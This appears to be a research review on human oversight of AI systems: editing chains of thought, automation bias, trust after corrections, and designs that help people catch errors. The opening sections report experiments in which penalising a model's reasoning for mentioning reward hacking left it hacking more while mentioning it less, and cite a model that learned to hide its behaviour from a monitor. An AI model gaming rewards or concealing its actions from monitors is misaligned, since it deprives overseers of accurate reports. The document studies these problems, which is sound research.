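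Google saw a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized the model's written reasoning for hacking. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

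If the 26% rise reflects a real increase in hacks, a model that hacked 100 times in a batch of tasks at the start would have hacked 126 times by the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

In a similar run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the affected run, though that run was small and no released model came from it.

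### From automated penalties to users' edits

Both penalties were automated, and neither experiment trained a model on users' edits. The claim that users' edits would have the same effect is therefore an inference, but the mechanism doesn't depend on who judges the text. If users delete sentences they dislike and developers reward the model for writing what survives, it will get more reward by leaving those sentences out.

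The risk depends on what users change. Replacing 6 feet with 5 feet corrects a fact that developers can check, and a model that learns from it should get more answers right. Deleting "I'll skip the tests" removes only the admission, not the behavior. Honeycutt and colleagues distinguish between correcting an objective error and moving a system closer to the user's own view. The second kind of feedback has no fixed right answer to check it against.

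Users correct only the errors they notice, and readers in *Critical or Compliant?* missed omissions about twice as often as contradictions. Training on users' edits could therefore remove the errors they notice but leave those they tend to miss.

Developers could reduce the risk by rewarding only the corrected answer or action, not the reasoning. They could also train lightly and test the model's behaviour without relying on its account of what it did. These precautions may become more important. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. A model with more control could more easily satisfy an editor without changing its behaviour.

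Another option is to reward reasoning for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models when their reasoning helped predict their output, without judging whether the reasoning looked acceptable. This made the models easier to monitor, including one that had learned to hide its behaviour from a monitor. The reward doesn't make the reasoning correct, so users would still have errors to find.

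### Using a correction to locate the fault

Developers can also use corrections to find which part of a model caused a mistake. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asks which draft she means even though there is only one such draft. Each time a supervisor has to step in, the researchers record the model's internal state at the moment it decided to ask.

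Researchers compared the models' internal states when they asked a question with their states when they simply acted, and found a pattern of activity associated with asking. When the researchers shifted that pattern in new cases, the five models they tested stopped asking and took the right action 72% to 100% of the time. Random shifts almost never had this effect. In four of the models, the internal state already showed that the request was clear, so training them to recognize clear requests would have targeted an ability they already had.

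The supervisor was a fixed rule with access to the right answer, not a person. Human raters who checked its verdicts almost always agreed with them, but real users would be less consistent. The researchers also chose models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, which ruled out most candidates.

Finding the fault did not reliably lead to a permanent repair. Zavattari and colleagues retrained only the layers involved in the decision, and this worked consistently in one of the five models. In three others, ordinary training on the corrected actions worked better.

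They had first planned to study a different fault, in which agents repeated a question the user had already answered. The fault disappeared without any training when the software showed the agent its own earlier question.

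## Does the power to edit make people trust a system too much?

Correcting a system can change what a user thinks of it, even if the system stays the same. Experiments on this seem to conflict. People were much more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts, but people who corrected a face detector's mistakes thought it was less accurate than people who only marked the mistakes did.

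The results conflict partly because the experiments measured different things, and a person can be happier to use a system without believing it is more accurate. The rest of the conflict may depend on how easily people can see that an answer is wrong. None of these experiments used a language model, so any conclusion drawn from them about editing a chain of thought is an inference.

### Forecasts people can adjust

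People often abandon a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It is not universal, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In the first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate how the student had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model's forecasts or their own. A second study, with 816 people online,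 varied how far participants could move each of the model's forecasts.

The table shows how many people chose the model.

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |

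The size of the change people were allowed to make hardly mattered. The option to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as the option to adjust them by up to 10, though 2 percentiles can do little about an average error of 17.5. People also didn't use all the freedom they had. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

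The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a model's forecasts and others another person's. Permission to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose to use them from 46% to 69% for the model and from 21% to 41% for the person.

In both of the main studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts ended up with more accurate ones because more of them used the model, though their adjustments often made the forecasts less accurate. A third study randomly assigned 818 people to different methods for making ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than those who could change them freely. People then chose a method for ten more forecasts. The average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who used only their own judgement, 20.3 for those who changed the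 model's forecasts freely, 18.2 for those who left them unchanged and 17.9 for those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles.

A rough calculation with these errors and the choices from the first study shows that harmful edits can still leave people better off on average. If 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is about 22.5 percentiles. If letting people adjust the model makes its forecasts 2 percentiles worse but raises the share who use it to 76%, the average error falls to about 21.2, because fewer people rely on their own, much worse forecasts. Someone who already gets her answers from a chatbot can't gain in this way, so a bad edit only makes her answers worse.

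A fourth group in the first study saw each of the model's forecasts before giving their own, and could change it as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with almost 19 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. Seeing the model's answer first apparently drew people towards it. That helped here because the model was better than they were, but it could also draw people towards a wrong answer.

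None of this shows overtrust. The model made better forecasts than its users, so they were right to rely on it more. In the first two studies, the groups also did not differ notably in how accurate they thought the model was or how confident they were in it. People apparently wanted some control over the forecasts and were willing to use the model once they had that control.

In the third study, people who had been able to adjust the model did have a higher opinion of it, relative to themselves, than people who had not. For the second set of forecasts, 30% of the first group chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of the other group. However, the other group had not yet made any forecasts of their own, so they had seen the model's errors but not theirs. This may have made them too confident in their own judgement.

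### Controls that do nothing

The adjustments in those studies were small but real. Psychologists have also studied whether people feel in control when their choices have no effect. Work going back to Langer (1975) suggested that choosing a lottery ticket makes people feel more likely to win, although every ticket has the same chance. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested this idea in 17 experiments with 10,825 people. They report that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

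The evidence on software controls has weakened in a similar way. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that was supposed to set how popular the posts in their social media feed were. For some participants, the slider only shuffled the posts. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

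Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the test with 762 people from a random sample of US households. In the original experiment, the broken slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

Fewer than a third of people moved the slider, and only they seemed more satisfied. Having the slider on the screen made no clear difference to the others. A button that only swapped the first two items in the feed also made no clear difference, so the pleasure of clicking probably wasn't the cause. Hsu and colleagues think that people who expected the slider to improve the feed felt that they had improved it, but the study did not measure expectations.

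They also suggest why the original effect was so large. The earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a broken slider let people see new ones. Some of their satisfaction may therefore have come from a real benefit.

Being satisfied with a feed is also different from believing that a system is accurate. An experiment cited by Hsu and colleagues is a closer parallel to overtrust. Participants judged an "emotion meter" for writing to be accurate, although its output was random.

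### Correcting a face detector

In studies of human teams, people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input and less when the leader ignored it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) expected people to treat software the same way. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance.

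One group fixed mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong and wasn't told that the system would learn. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, regardless of what people did.

People who fixed the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when it was improving. Both groups could tell whether accuracy was rising or falling, so the difference wasn't simply a failure to notice the improvement. The researchers suspected that people remembered mistakes more easily because they had to fix them, while correct results needed no work.

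But the two groups had also heard different things about the system, which could have affected their opinions. The first of the three experiments that Honeycutt and colleagues published in 2026 separated the effect of what people did from the effect of what they heard. It had 107 participants and kept the system's accuracy at 80%. Some people fixed the boxes and others only marked mistakes, and within each group, only some heard that the system was learning from them.

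Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference. This is a fairly weak test, because the people who were told this were only mildly convinced. Their average agreement that the system used their feedback correctly was 4.71 out of 7.

According to the paper's abstract, fixing mistakes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. But neither effect was statistically significant in this experiment, although the p-value for perceived accuracy was 0.050, at the usual cutoff. The only significant effect was that people who fixed the boxes gave a more negative account of how they thought the system had changed than people who only marked mistakes.

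The evidence for lower trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment. The later experiment also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### The same test with text

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used a program that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks by subject and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice. One experiment had 144 online workers and the other had 94 university students. One group only reviewed the results, another corrected the subject, and a third could also replace the highlighted words with ones they thought more relevant.

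The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. All three thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Editing cannot explain this belief, because people who had corrected nothing and had heard only that researchers would review their responses later also held it.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the kind of correction explains the difference between faces and text. A photograph either has a face in a particular place or it doesn't, so fixing a box corrects an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so changing those words may feel more like teaching the program their own judgment.

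This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. Some of the people who worked with text also corrected the subject of each passage, which has only one right answer. They were no more critical of the program than people who corrected nothing. The text program also gave reasons for its choices, while the face detector did not. People may forgive a mistake more easily when the system shows an understandable reason for it.

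### Reasons without a way to reply

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined using a program to sort their boss's email into messages about hockey and baseball, and each reviewed 20 messages. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction, and the others saw only the prediction. Some could give no feedback, some could confirm or correct the topic, and some could suggest three useful words for each message.

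The program in the first experiment had learned from only 16 messages and was right about 76% of the time. Seeing its reasons made people trust it less and feel more frustrated, probably because many of the highlighted words were poor clues. Being able to give either kind of feedback made people trust it more and feel less frustrated.

However, people who suggested words also rated the program's current accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback did, even though suggesting words raised one measure of trust. The wording of the questions may explain this. The trust question was about future use, since it asked whether people would trust the program to sort the boss's mail, and people who suggested words expected the program to improve.

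They had good reason to expect this. The program did not use any feedback during the session, but when Smith-Renner and colleagues applied it afterwards, the suggested words raised average accuracy to 86% and the corrected topics raised it to about 84%.

People who gave no feedback had less reason to expect improvement, yet 53% of them thought the program would now correctly sort a message it had got wrong earlier. One person explained that such programs "get better as they function". Only 13% of this group pointed out that the program had nothing to learn from.

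The results changed in the second experiment, which used a program that was right about 94% of the time. People who suggested words without seeing the program's reasons trusted it less than people who saw no reasons and had no way to respond. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people dislike giving detailed help when they can't see why the program needs it. The suggestions improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but people who made them still expected more improvement than the others did.

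### Do people remember the errors they correct?

If fixing an error makes it easier to remember, editing a system's output will tend to make people think it makes more mistakes than only reading the output would. This would explain the 2020 result with the face detector, where both groups had to spot the mistakes but only one spent time fixing them. It would also explain why people who suggested words thought the weaker email program was less accurate, while there was no such effect with the stronger one. The weaker program made five mistakes in 20 messages and the stronger one made two.

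The textbook experiments fit this explanation less well, because correcting the program had no detectable effect on people's opinion of it. But participants had fewer mistakes to remember, nine compared with 18 for the face detector. None of the researchers tested what people remembered. As Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledged in 2020, people may also have disliked the system because fixing its mistakes was extra work.

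### Do people feel that an edited system is partly theirs?

People may value a system more after adjusting it to their taste. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study in which people who could adjust the settings of a program that recommends academic papers thought the same recommendations were more relevant. The students who edited their news profiles also trusted the system more, although their results were worse on average.

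A sense of ownership could also make adjustable forecasts more appealing, but it doesn't easily explain why people liked moving a forecast by 2 percentiles almost as much as moving it by 10, since the smaller change adds very little of their own judgement. Nor does it easily explain why many gave up the chance to adjust the model after trying it. Dietvorst and colleagues instead suggest that people accept a model's mistakes more easily when they can step in if a forecast looks wrong. On this view, people mostly want protection against a bad answer, and even a small correction gives them some.

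### Do people see the changes they expect?

Users' expectations are the best available explanation for the small effect of the broken slider. They also help explain why people trusted the weaker email program more when they could give it feedback. If many users assume that such programs improve with use, expectations may also explain why people who gave the textbook program no feedback thought it was improving.

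The face detector results count against this explanation. Hearing that the system was learning did not make people think better of it, and all the groups thought it was getting worse. Perhaps expectations matter less when mistakes are obvious. A missing box around a face is easy to notice, but nobody can tell at a glance whether a feed is slightly more popular than it would otherwise have been.

These explanations are compatible. Someone who fixes a mistake may remember it, expect the system to do better next time and still prefer being able to intervene. A questionnaire about past accuracy would mostly measure the memory, and one about future use would mostly measure the expectation. This could explain much of the apparent conflict, although no single experiment has measured all three.

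### When distrust is the mistake

The lower trust seen in the results with the face detector may make people more careful, but people can also trust a system too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is right 80% of the time and a user working alone is right 72% of the time. If correcting the system's mistakes convinces her that it is right only 65% of the time, she will use her own answers instead and get eight fewer right in every 100.

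Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators distrusted their automatic alarms and switched them off, and accidents increased significantly.

The face detector experiments could not show whether fixing mistakes made people better at oversight. Everyone had to judge every photograph, and the researchers excluded anyone who recognized fewer than 75% of the detector's correct results or fewer than 75% of its mistakes. The remaining participants were therefore good at spotting errors, whether or not they fixed them.

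### Which cases resemble a chain of thought?

A user who sees that a model has converted 60 inches to 6 feet and changes it to 5 is doing much the same thing as someone fixing a box around a face, because there is one right answer and she knows it. If these experiments are any guide, she is more likely to end up with a lower opinion of the model than a higher one.

But a mistake can lower someone's trust only if they notice it. The face detector's users had to check every result, while someone reading a chain of thought can skip most of it. Readers of the exam answers, who often couldn't solve the problems themselves, accepted about half of the wrong ones.

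Advice is more like a news profile or a list of relevant words. If a user changes a model's assumptions about a difficult friend, there is no answer key to check the change against, and the new response may seem better because it reflects what she said. But trust doesn't always rise. Hippo's users split evenly between those who read its responses more cautiously than plain-text ones and those who read them less cautiously.

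An edit that the model ignores resembles the broken slider. The user changes a sentence and new text appears, so she may naturally assume that her change produced it. If the answer still looks wrong, she may blame her wording, just as people with the slider often blamed themselves. The repeat of that experiment suggests that such a control adds little satisfaction by itself, but it did not test whether people believed false answers.

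The people who suggested words for sorting email could hope that their suggestions would later improve the program, but a chatbot usually doesn't learn from edits to its chain of thought. A user who corrects the same kind of error in a chatbot's reasoning every day might believe she is teaching it, and so check its work less carefully.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave some people editable intermediate reasoning and others a read-only version. Editing image concepts or agents' plans did not reliably raise people's general trust in the system. But that trust can differ from their trust in an answer they helped produce. Someone who has just fixed three mistakes may think the model is right only 70% of the time but her corrected answers are right 95% of the time. She could judge the model fairly, or even too harshly, and still accept corrected answers that are wrong. To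 detect this, researchers would have to ask for the two estimates separately.

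## Why do people leave errors standing, and which designs help?

In many of these experiments, people left more errors standing than they corrected. Those who could edit the bird model's concepts changed only a third of the wrong ones. Most people who could check an agent's actions still let it book the wrong trip to Japan.

People check less carefully when a system is checking too. They also start from its answer and tend to read new evidence as support for it. Checking also takes time, and the likely benefit often seems too small to justify it. Some designs make people check more carefully or make checking easier, but each has a drawback. Researchers have tested most of these designs only on people who could read a system's output but not edit its reasoning.

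### Looking less carefully

Psychologists measured automation bias in simulated cockpits long before ChatGPT. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these six wrong instructions, even though the researchers had told them that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not.

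These students did not overtrust the aid. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the problem. In the experiments with concepts and plans, editing did not reliably raise people's general trust, but given Skitka's results, that is not very reassuring.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute these errors largely to how people direct their attention, and report them among experts as well as novices. Someone may follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid because she never looked at the gauge, because she looked but believed the aid instead, or because she looked without taking in the reading. Being able to edit a display does not by itself prevent any of these.

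Doctors who use language models have a similar problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether wrong advice from a chatbot harmed doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors, who had completed 20 hours of AI training, worked on six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors given a version with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given an error-free version, NEJM Clinician reports. Part of the gap may come from good advice helping the second group.

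People don't always defer to a system. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and they were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that a system fails to mention. The students in Skitka's study made that error far more often with the aid than without it.

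### Starting from the system's answer

People's judgements tend to shift towards the first number or draft they see, an effect called anchoring. This may explain why people in the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues who saw a model's forecasts before giving their own stayed close to them.

Experts can also give up a correct judgement after seeing a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the system's side of an important 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

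The 38 harmful changes were about 7% of all assessments. In some of those assessments the advice was right, so wrong advice must have misled people more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

Written drafts can influence people in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both their texts and their opinions moved towards the chatbot's suggestions.

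Anchoring is hard to avoid when users edit a chain of thought, because they have to read the model's reasoning before they can change it. By then they have seen which facts the model included and in what order. They may improve individual sentences without asking whether the whole approach is right.

### Finding support for the model's answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that it hinders oversight of models that know more than the people checking them. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

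GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. They estimated the probability of each answer before seeing GPT-4's response, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research.

Researching the questions made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, in which participants earned $15 for each right answer. Overall, people got 73% to 74% of the questions right, so hours of research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

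Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever people found support for any part of an answer, they became more confident in all of it. Someone checking a chain of thought could make the same mistake by looking up two easy facts and trusting the conclusion. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the online sources may have been misleading or hard to understand.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73% correct, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but the group was very small and people were not randomly assigned to it.

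An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how people catch errors. The 192 participants could question a chatbot about its answers. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer even though the model had answered incorrectly when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, combined what they learned from different questions, or both.

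A user might find contradictions in a similar way by changing an assumption in a chain of thought and checking whether the later steps still make sense. Nobody has tested this, and it would not reveal a model's errors if they were consistent with each other.

### When checking seems not to be worth it

Accepting an answer without checking it can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is wrong 5% of the time. A check takes three minutes and catches half of the errors, and each uncaught error takes an hour to fix. On average, a check then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes, half as long as the check takes.

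If the model were wrong 20% of the time, the same check would save six minutes and be worth doing. As models improve, users therefore have less reason to check any single answer, and the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed. This is a problem when a mistake does serious harm or when it harms someone other than the user.

An explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This fits the experiments on written reasoning, where people caught a larger share of the errors in school arithmetic than in hard exam problems.

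The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction required extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking tables of emissions data showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save work. Participants who disliked AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but also changed more labels that were already right.

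The people in these experiments corrected a system's output rather than its reasoning, but the finding may also apply to reasoning. A user who can object to a step only by rewriting it may let a doubtful step pass. A button that marks the step as doubtful would let her object without knowing the right answer.

### What careful users do differently

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people used a chatbot that gave them plausible false information. Participants ranked the items most useful for surviving in the desert or on the moon, summarized a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the article summary and 20 in the travel information, and instructed the chatbot to defend the errors if anyone objected.

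In the travel task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the article and travel tasks, careful users also tended to read the instructions closely before they used the chatbot.

People did not always correct the problems they noticed. In the ranking task, some people who relied heavily on the chatbot questioned its answer and then accepted it anyway. One participant said they had explained why they disagreed with the chatbot, "and it convinced me".

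Participants edited their own documents, not the chatbot's reasoning. The study also can't show that editing makes people careful, because careful people may edit more. It does suggest that software could detect warning signs, such as a user pasting several paragraphs unchanged.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

If people leave errors standing because they see the system's answer first, an obvious remedy is to make them answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that force people to think before they accept a recommendation. Such designs can reduce overreliance, but they take more mental effort and, as Liu and colleagues warn, may lead people to reject good answers.

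Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect people from its errors. The pathologists, the people who played hiring managers, and Recchia and colleagues' participants had all made their own estimates first. In the chatbot experiment, first answers were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so people had little reason to stick to them.

The remedy may suit an editable chain of thought if the user writes down her requirements rather than an answer. For example, before opening the reasoning about a trip, she could list her budget, her dates and anything she wants to avoid, then check whether each item appears. This might help with omissions, the errors readers found hardest to notice, but researchers have not tested it with editing.

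### Flags on doubtful steps

Software can also check the reasoning and mark suspicious steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a chain of thought into sentences. It looks up factual claims online and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from the earlier steps. It marks errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them.

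In a test on 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found about 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error, found 66% of the wrong sentences, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

Suppose 10 of 100 checkable sentences are wrong. At these rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 of them, 8 wrong and 18 correct. Checking 26 sentences is easier than checking 100, but a user who edited every flagged sentence would mostly be changing correct ones.

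Some of the false alarms occur because the logic program flags even small gaps and unstated assumptions. This is useful because the gaps and assumptions, though possibly harmless, may also be the omissions that people tend to miss.

The two wrong sentences without flags pose a different danger, because readers may assume that an unflagged sentence is correct. The students in Skitka's study similarly missed events that their aid did not report.

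Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to examine two chains of thought and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. There was no comparison group, so the ratings can't show whether they found more errors than they would have by reading plain text. Participants could not edit the reasoning, and some asked to be able to.

### Prompts to check every line

KAIST Wonder Lab (2026) built Thinking-box, a tool that adds short prompts throughout a chatbot's answer. The prompts are based on common types of false statement and encourage the reader to check each line. They don't include a verdict on whether the line is true, so they can't mislead the reader with a wrong one.

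In a study with 16 people, the prompts significantly improved participants' ability to filter out false claims, but using them took more time and mental effort than using verdicts from another AI system. Participants read answers and did not edit any reasoning. This approach would be slow for long chains of thought. Those that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so spending ten seconds on each sentence would take 24 minutes.

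Skitka tried a much simpler prompt in a second experiment with 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. The prompt made no difference, and neither did working in pairs. A prompt probably needs to tell people what to check, and they need time to do it. Skitka's students may have had too little time because they also had to keep an aircraft on course.

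### Evidence without a verdict

Another design shows people the evidence a system found but not its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and was right only about 60% of the time.

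When the assistant was right, people who saw its search results and quotations judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5%, a difference that chance could explain, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts reached 86% accuracy when the assistant was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Warnings that the information could be misleading did not prevent this harm. Showing arguments for two different verdicts avoided the harm but brought no benefit, perhaps because people ignored the arguments.

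These results are a problem for editable reasoning, because users have to see the material that misled people in order to edit it. A designer could show the evidence first and reveal the reasoning only after users had formed their own view. Participants in this study could rate the sentences but not correct the assistant, so it is unclear whether editing would have reduced the harm.

The quotations also stopped improving people's judgements in a later round, when practice had made people more accurate without help. Showing the assistant's full work, including its verdicts and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate than working alone. A company that tested its design only on beginners could miss these changes.

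### Showing what an edit changed

EluciDebug marked the predictions that changed after each edit and let users undo their edits. This is the only one of these remedies designed from the start for editing a system's reasoning. Researchers tested it together with the tool's other features, so its own effect is unknown.

The same display would be harder to interpret with a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a user corrects the width of the bathroom, and the answer changes from 60 square feet to 50. The model might have given the right answer on a second attempt even without her correction.

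To test whether an edit affected the answer, the software could generate ten answers from the original reasoning and ten from the edited version. If the model gave 50 square feet once in the first set and nine times in the second, the edit probably made the difference. If it gave that answer nine times in both, the edit had little effect. This test would help keep users from thinking they control the answer when they don't, but the software would have to generate 20 answers instead of one.

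Undo is simpler to provide, since the software can save the old text and answer. But the user still has to recognize that her edit made things worse, and a display of changes doesn't show which answer is right.

### Planted errors

An organization that relies on people to catch errors can plant some and measure how often people catch them. Anthropic replaced permission requests with dangerous commands, and most of its testers approved them. With an editable chain of thought, the organization could also check whether people fix the planted errors they notice. It could include unaltered chains it knows to be correct to measure how often people change sound reasoning.

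Reliable results require many planted errors. If someone catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Each planted error also takes her time, and someone has to make sure it never reaches a real decision. The errors also need to resemble the model's own mistakes, because a person who catches every wrong sum may still miss a false assumption.

Encountering errors may not make people more alert. In *Bias in the Loop*, the accuracy of the first three tables people saw had no clear effect on how they corrected the next seven. Planted errors may therefore be more useful for measuring oversight than for improving it, unless people learn afterwards what they missed. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers, but no one has run a comparable test in which people could edit a chain of thought.

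### Telling people about the bias

Skitka's second experiment also tested training. Some students were taught that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and were shown how to avoid it. They followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably help.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

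If Skitka's results apply to these systems, teaching overseers about automation bias should help them reject some wrong recommendations. But the training did not reduce how often students missed events that the aid failed to announce.
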